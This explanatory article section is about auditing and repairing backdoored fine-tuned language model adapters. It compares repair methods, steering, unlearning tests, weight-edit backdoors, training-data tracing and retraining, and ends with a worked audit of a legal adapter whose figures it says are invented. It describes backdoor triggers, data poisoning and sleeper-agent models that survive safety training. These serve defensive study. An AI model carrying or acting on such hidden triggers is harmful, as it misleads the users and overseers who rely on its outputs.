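In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) worked on a detector and also compared three repairs on one backdoored adapter for IMDB film reviews. They included supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on clean examples, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Repair | Attack success | Accuracy |
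|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 0% | 64.6% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2% | 96.1% |

With no attack, the success rate would have been 4.6%, because even a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake. Fine-mixing came close to that rate and lowered accuracy by less than one point. (One passage in the paper gives fine-mixing's accuracy as 93.92%, but the table lists that figure for supervised fine-tuning.) DPO brought the success rate below 4.6%, but the model got over a third of the reviews wrong. It may simply have stopped giving the attacker's answer to most inputs.

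Clean fine-tuning removed most of this backdoor, but it had almost no effect on those in Zhang and colleagues' BERT models, and safety training failed to remove the one in *Sleeper Agents*. Someone repairing a downloaded adapter can't tell which of these cases it resembles. Without knowing the trigger, they can measure how much accuracy the repair lost but not how much of the backdoor remains.

Newer methods are designed to be more selective. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes one that finds the directions in an adapter that carry a hidden command and removes them without retraining. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and the model kept its new skills. Another method trains several known backdoors into copies of the suspect model, then suppresses the components that all of them alter. It needs neither the trigger nor a clean model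 for comparison. Both methods may have more difficulty sparing a legitimate rule that depends on a single phrase, since such a rule may well use the same components as a backdoor.

### Steering away from a backdoor

Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, can also repair a model without changing its weights. If a backdoor depends on some direction, steering in the opposite direction might switch it off.

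*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The concern was "abliterated" models, which have been altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names. All of them differ from their originals for an announced reason, which would make a backdoor's changes easier to hide.

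Steering along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post on defection probes worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a direction can show that a backdoor is active even if it doesn't control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* found a similar difference between the features that identified its trigger and those that caused the model to switch languages.

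Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice test only checks which of a few options the model picks, and a model may still pick the right one when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. A law firm that repairs a drafting model should therefore have lawyers read the model's drafts.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a removal look more complete than it is. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports on a study of 23 public models whose developers had tried to make them forget how to carry out cyberattacks. On the standard multiple-choice test, the models' accuracy fell towards chance. But when Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer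 first on most of the questions the original model had got right. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back. These models had no planted backdoor, but the study suggests that a repair may suppress a behaviour while leaving the means of producing it in place.

### What evidence from outside the model can show

Questions about who wanted a behaviour, and whether anyone declared it, call for other evidence.

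| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declared specification | Whether the maker announced a behaviour | Whether the model has others |
| Signed provenance | Who released the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the signer's training was honest |
| Training data | Which examples could have taught a behaviour, and who supplied them | Whether the maker used exactly these data |
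| Independent retraining | Whether the declared data and base model produce the behaviour | Who wanted it |

A specification is useful only if it describes what the model does on which inputs. For example, "Adapted for supply contracts" rules out almost no behavior, while a single contract can disprove "Warns about unlimited liability unless another clause caps it."

Provenance matters because someone can alter a model without training it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft planted a backdoor by editing a very small part of a model's stored weights. Microsoft says advanced AI agents can spot such edits, but that reliable detection requires the original weights and no scan can prove a model safe. A signature lets a user check that the file is the one the developer released, but it doesn't protect the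 user if the developer's own data were poisoned.

Microsoft recommends comparing every model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. It says ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted edits make large changes to a few weight vectors. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, objecting that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for using AI agents as auditors. Treating concentrated changes as suspicious could also produce false alarms, because in some of the models that Shone and Dunlap studied, a small group of altered neurons caused a change that the developers had announced.

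Training data are the most direct evidence of what a model could have learned, but reading them isn't always enough. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes earlier work in which one model learned political censorship and other traits from another model's answers, even after researchers had filtered out the documents that obviously showed the trait. If a supplier used a language model to write its training examples, the set as a whole could pass on a bias even if each example looked harmless.

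### Tracing a bad answer to its training examples

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, a tool for searching a code-completion model's training data after the model has written insecure code. It needs the fine-tuning data and one reported incident, consisting of the prompt and the insecure code.

GPT-4.1 first turns the incident into a structured description of the flaw that ignores details such as variable names. A smaller model then converts the insecure code c and every piece dᵢ of a training file d into vectors, and scores the file by its most similar piece:

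score(d) = maxᵢ similarity(c, dᵢ)

Using the maximum makes a short malicious function stand out even in a long, ordinary file. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks the 500 highest-scoring files one at a time for the described flaw.

Gao and colleagues mixed 20 poisoned files (140 for one type of attack) into 80,000 clean ones. Across eight types of attack and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones. Removing the files it traced cut attack success from between 17% and 89% to 3% or lower.

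A false positive rate of 72 in 80,000 is under 0.1%, but poisoned files were so rare that most flagged files were clean. With 20 poisoned files in the data, only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a related doubt. The three flaws, such as switching off certificate checks, are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate is informative only if the clean files include code that resembles the poisoned code. Gao and colleagues drew their clean files at random from popular GitHub projects, so most were probably unrelated to these flaws. The error rate among the files GPT-4.1 judges is a better measure of the difficulty. It judges only the 500 files per incident that look most like the attack, of which about 480 would be clean. If the 25 to 72 false alarms came from a single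 incident, it wrongly flagged 5% to 15% of those clean files.

Some of those files may contain the same flaw because of a programmer's honest mistake. Removing such a file could still make the model safer. CodeTracer identifies examples that could have taught the behaviour. Gao and colleagues assume that the incident came from an attack and that the user reported it honestly. They suggest a human check for fabricated reports.

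### Training the model again

If the supplier provides the training data, the auditor can train new adapters on the same base model and test them with the suspicious input. The auditor compares behaviour rather than weights, because training is partly random and the new weights won't match the supplier's exactly.

| Does the base model react? | Do the new adapters react? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
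| Yes | Yes | The base model |
| No | Yes | The declared data |
| No | No | Undeclared data, different training settings or edited weights |

Chance could also explain the last row, since a weak backdoor may form in some training runs but not in others. If five new adapters trained on the declared data show no reaction, that data could still produce a reaction in up to 45% of runs. This limit comes from the same formula as for detectors tested on a few clean models.

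An auditor who gets this far may no longer need the supplier's adapter. A new adapter can't contain weights that the supplier secretly edited, though it may still have anything learned from the data or inherited from the base model.

### An audit of a legal adapter

The law firm with the "Halden terms" problem could combine these steps as follows. All the figures are again invented.

The firm starts with the declared purpose. The supplier says the adapter warns about risky clauses in supply contracts, learned from 12,000 contracts with lawyers' notes, and has no special exceptions. The firm turns this into a testable requirement that the model must warn about unlimited liability unless the contract caps it. It checks the signature and the declared base model. It also checks whether the activation differences suggest anything other than contracts. Minder and colleagues could often tell from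 such differences what a narrow fine-tune was about.

In the scan that follows, no score crosses a threshold, but "Halden terms" is near the top of a list of phrases that reduce warnings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but that none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. The firm therefore treats the listed phrases as leads. An empty list would not have justified skipping the data check.

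The firm then runs the controlled test of the candidate trigger. As before, the phrase suppresses the suspect model's warnings even when the contract says that the terms don't apply, which violates the requirement.

For the data check, the firm searches the 12,000 contracts and finds 180 that mention the Halden terms. In 150 of them, a master agreement caps liability, so the lawyers' notes correctly omit a warning. The other 30 have no cap, but their notes also omit a warning, and all 30 came from the same outside contributor. The firm then trains new adapters on three versions of the data and tests them on contracts that mention the terms but have no cap.

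| Training data | Correct warnings |
|---|---|
| All 12,000 contracts | 8% |
| Without the 30 | 71% |
| Without the 30, plus 40 uncapped contracts that mention the terms and have correct notes | 93% |

The declared data are enough to produce the behaviour, so the firm need not assume that someone edited the weights. The 30 contracts cause most of it, but the 150 correct ones also teach the model to treat the name as a sign that liability is capped, and correcting that requires counterexamples. The contributor may have been an attacker or a careless lawyer using a template. The firm can ask the contributor and look at who benefits from the missing warnings.

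The firm can decide what to use before it knows whether the supplier's adapter contains a backdoor. It rejects the adapter for breaking the requirement and considers using the third version instead. That version could still contain a trigger from some other part of the data, so the firm has lawyers read the liability clauses in its largest contracts. If the model could also send messages or change files, Microsoft's advice would be to give it only the permissions it needs and require human approval for actions with serious consequences.

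| Step | Published evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Diffing can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning | What the model ought to do |
| Scan | Scans catch some planted backdoors, with no known false positive rate for legal specialists | Which leads to pursue |
| Candidate trigger | The firm's own controlled test | Whether the effect breaks the requirement |
| Data check | Tracing worked for insecure code | Whether it works for contracts, and whether the 30 notes were deliberate |
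| Decision | None that settles it | How much risk to accept |

### If the supplier withholds the data

A supplier may have good reason to keep its data private, since contracts are usually confidential. The firm can still test the requirement, scan the adapter and check any candidate trigger. In the Halden case that would be enough to reject the adapter, though the firm would never learn about the 30 contracts. The supplier might also let a third party that both sides trust search the data and repeat the training.

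The decision is harder when the scan has found nothing and the data are unavailable. The firm could apply fine-mixing with its own clean contracts, but it would have no trigger to check the result with. It could instead train an adapter on those contracts from the base model and do without the supplier. On Zhang and colleagues' harder tasks, the two approaches differed in accuracy by only a few points once there were 512 clean examples.

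The choice then depends on costs and on the probability of a harmful backdoor, which the firm has to guess. Suppose it puts that probability at 1 in 500 and the loss from a missed clause at £2 million. The expected loss is £4,000, so training its own adapter for £3,000 would be worthwhile if the result were about as accurate. At 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is only £400.
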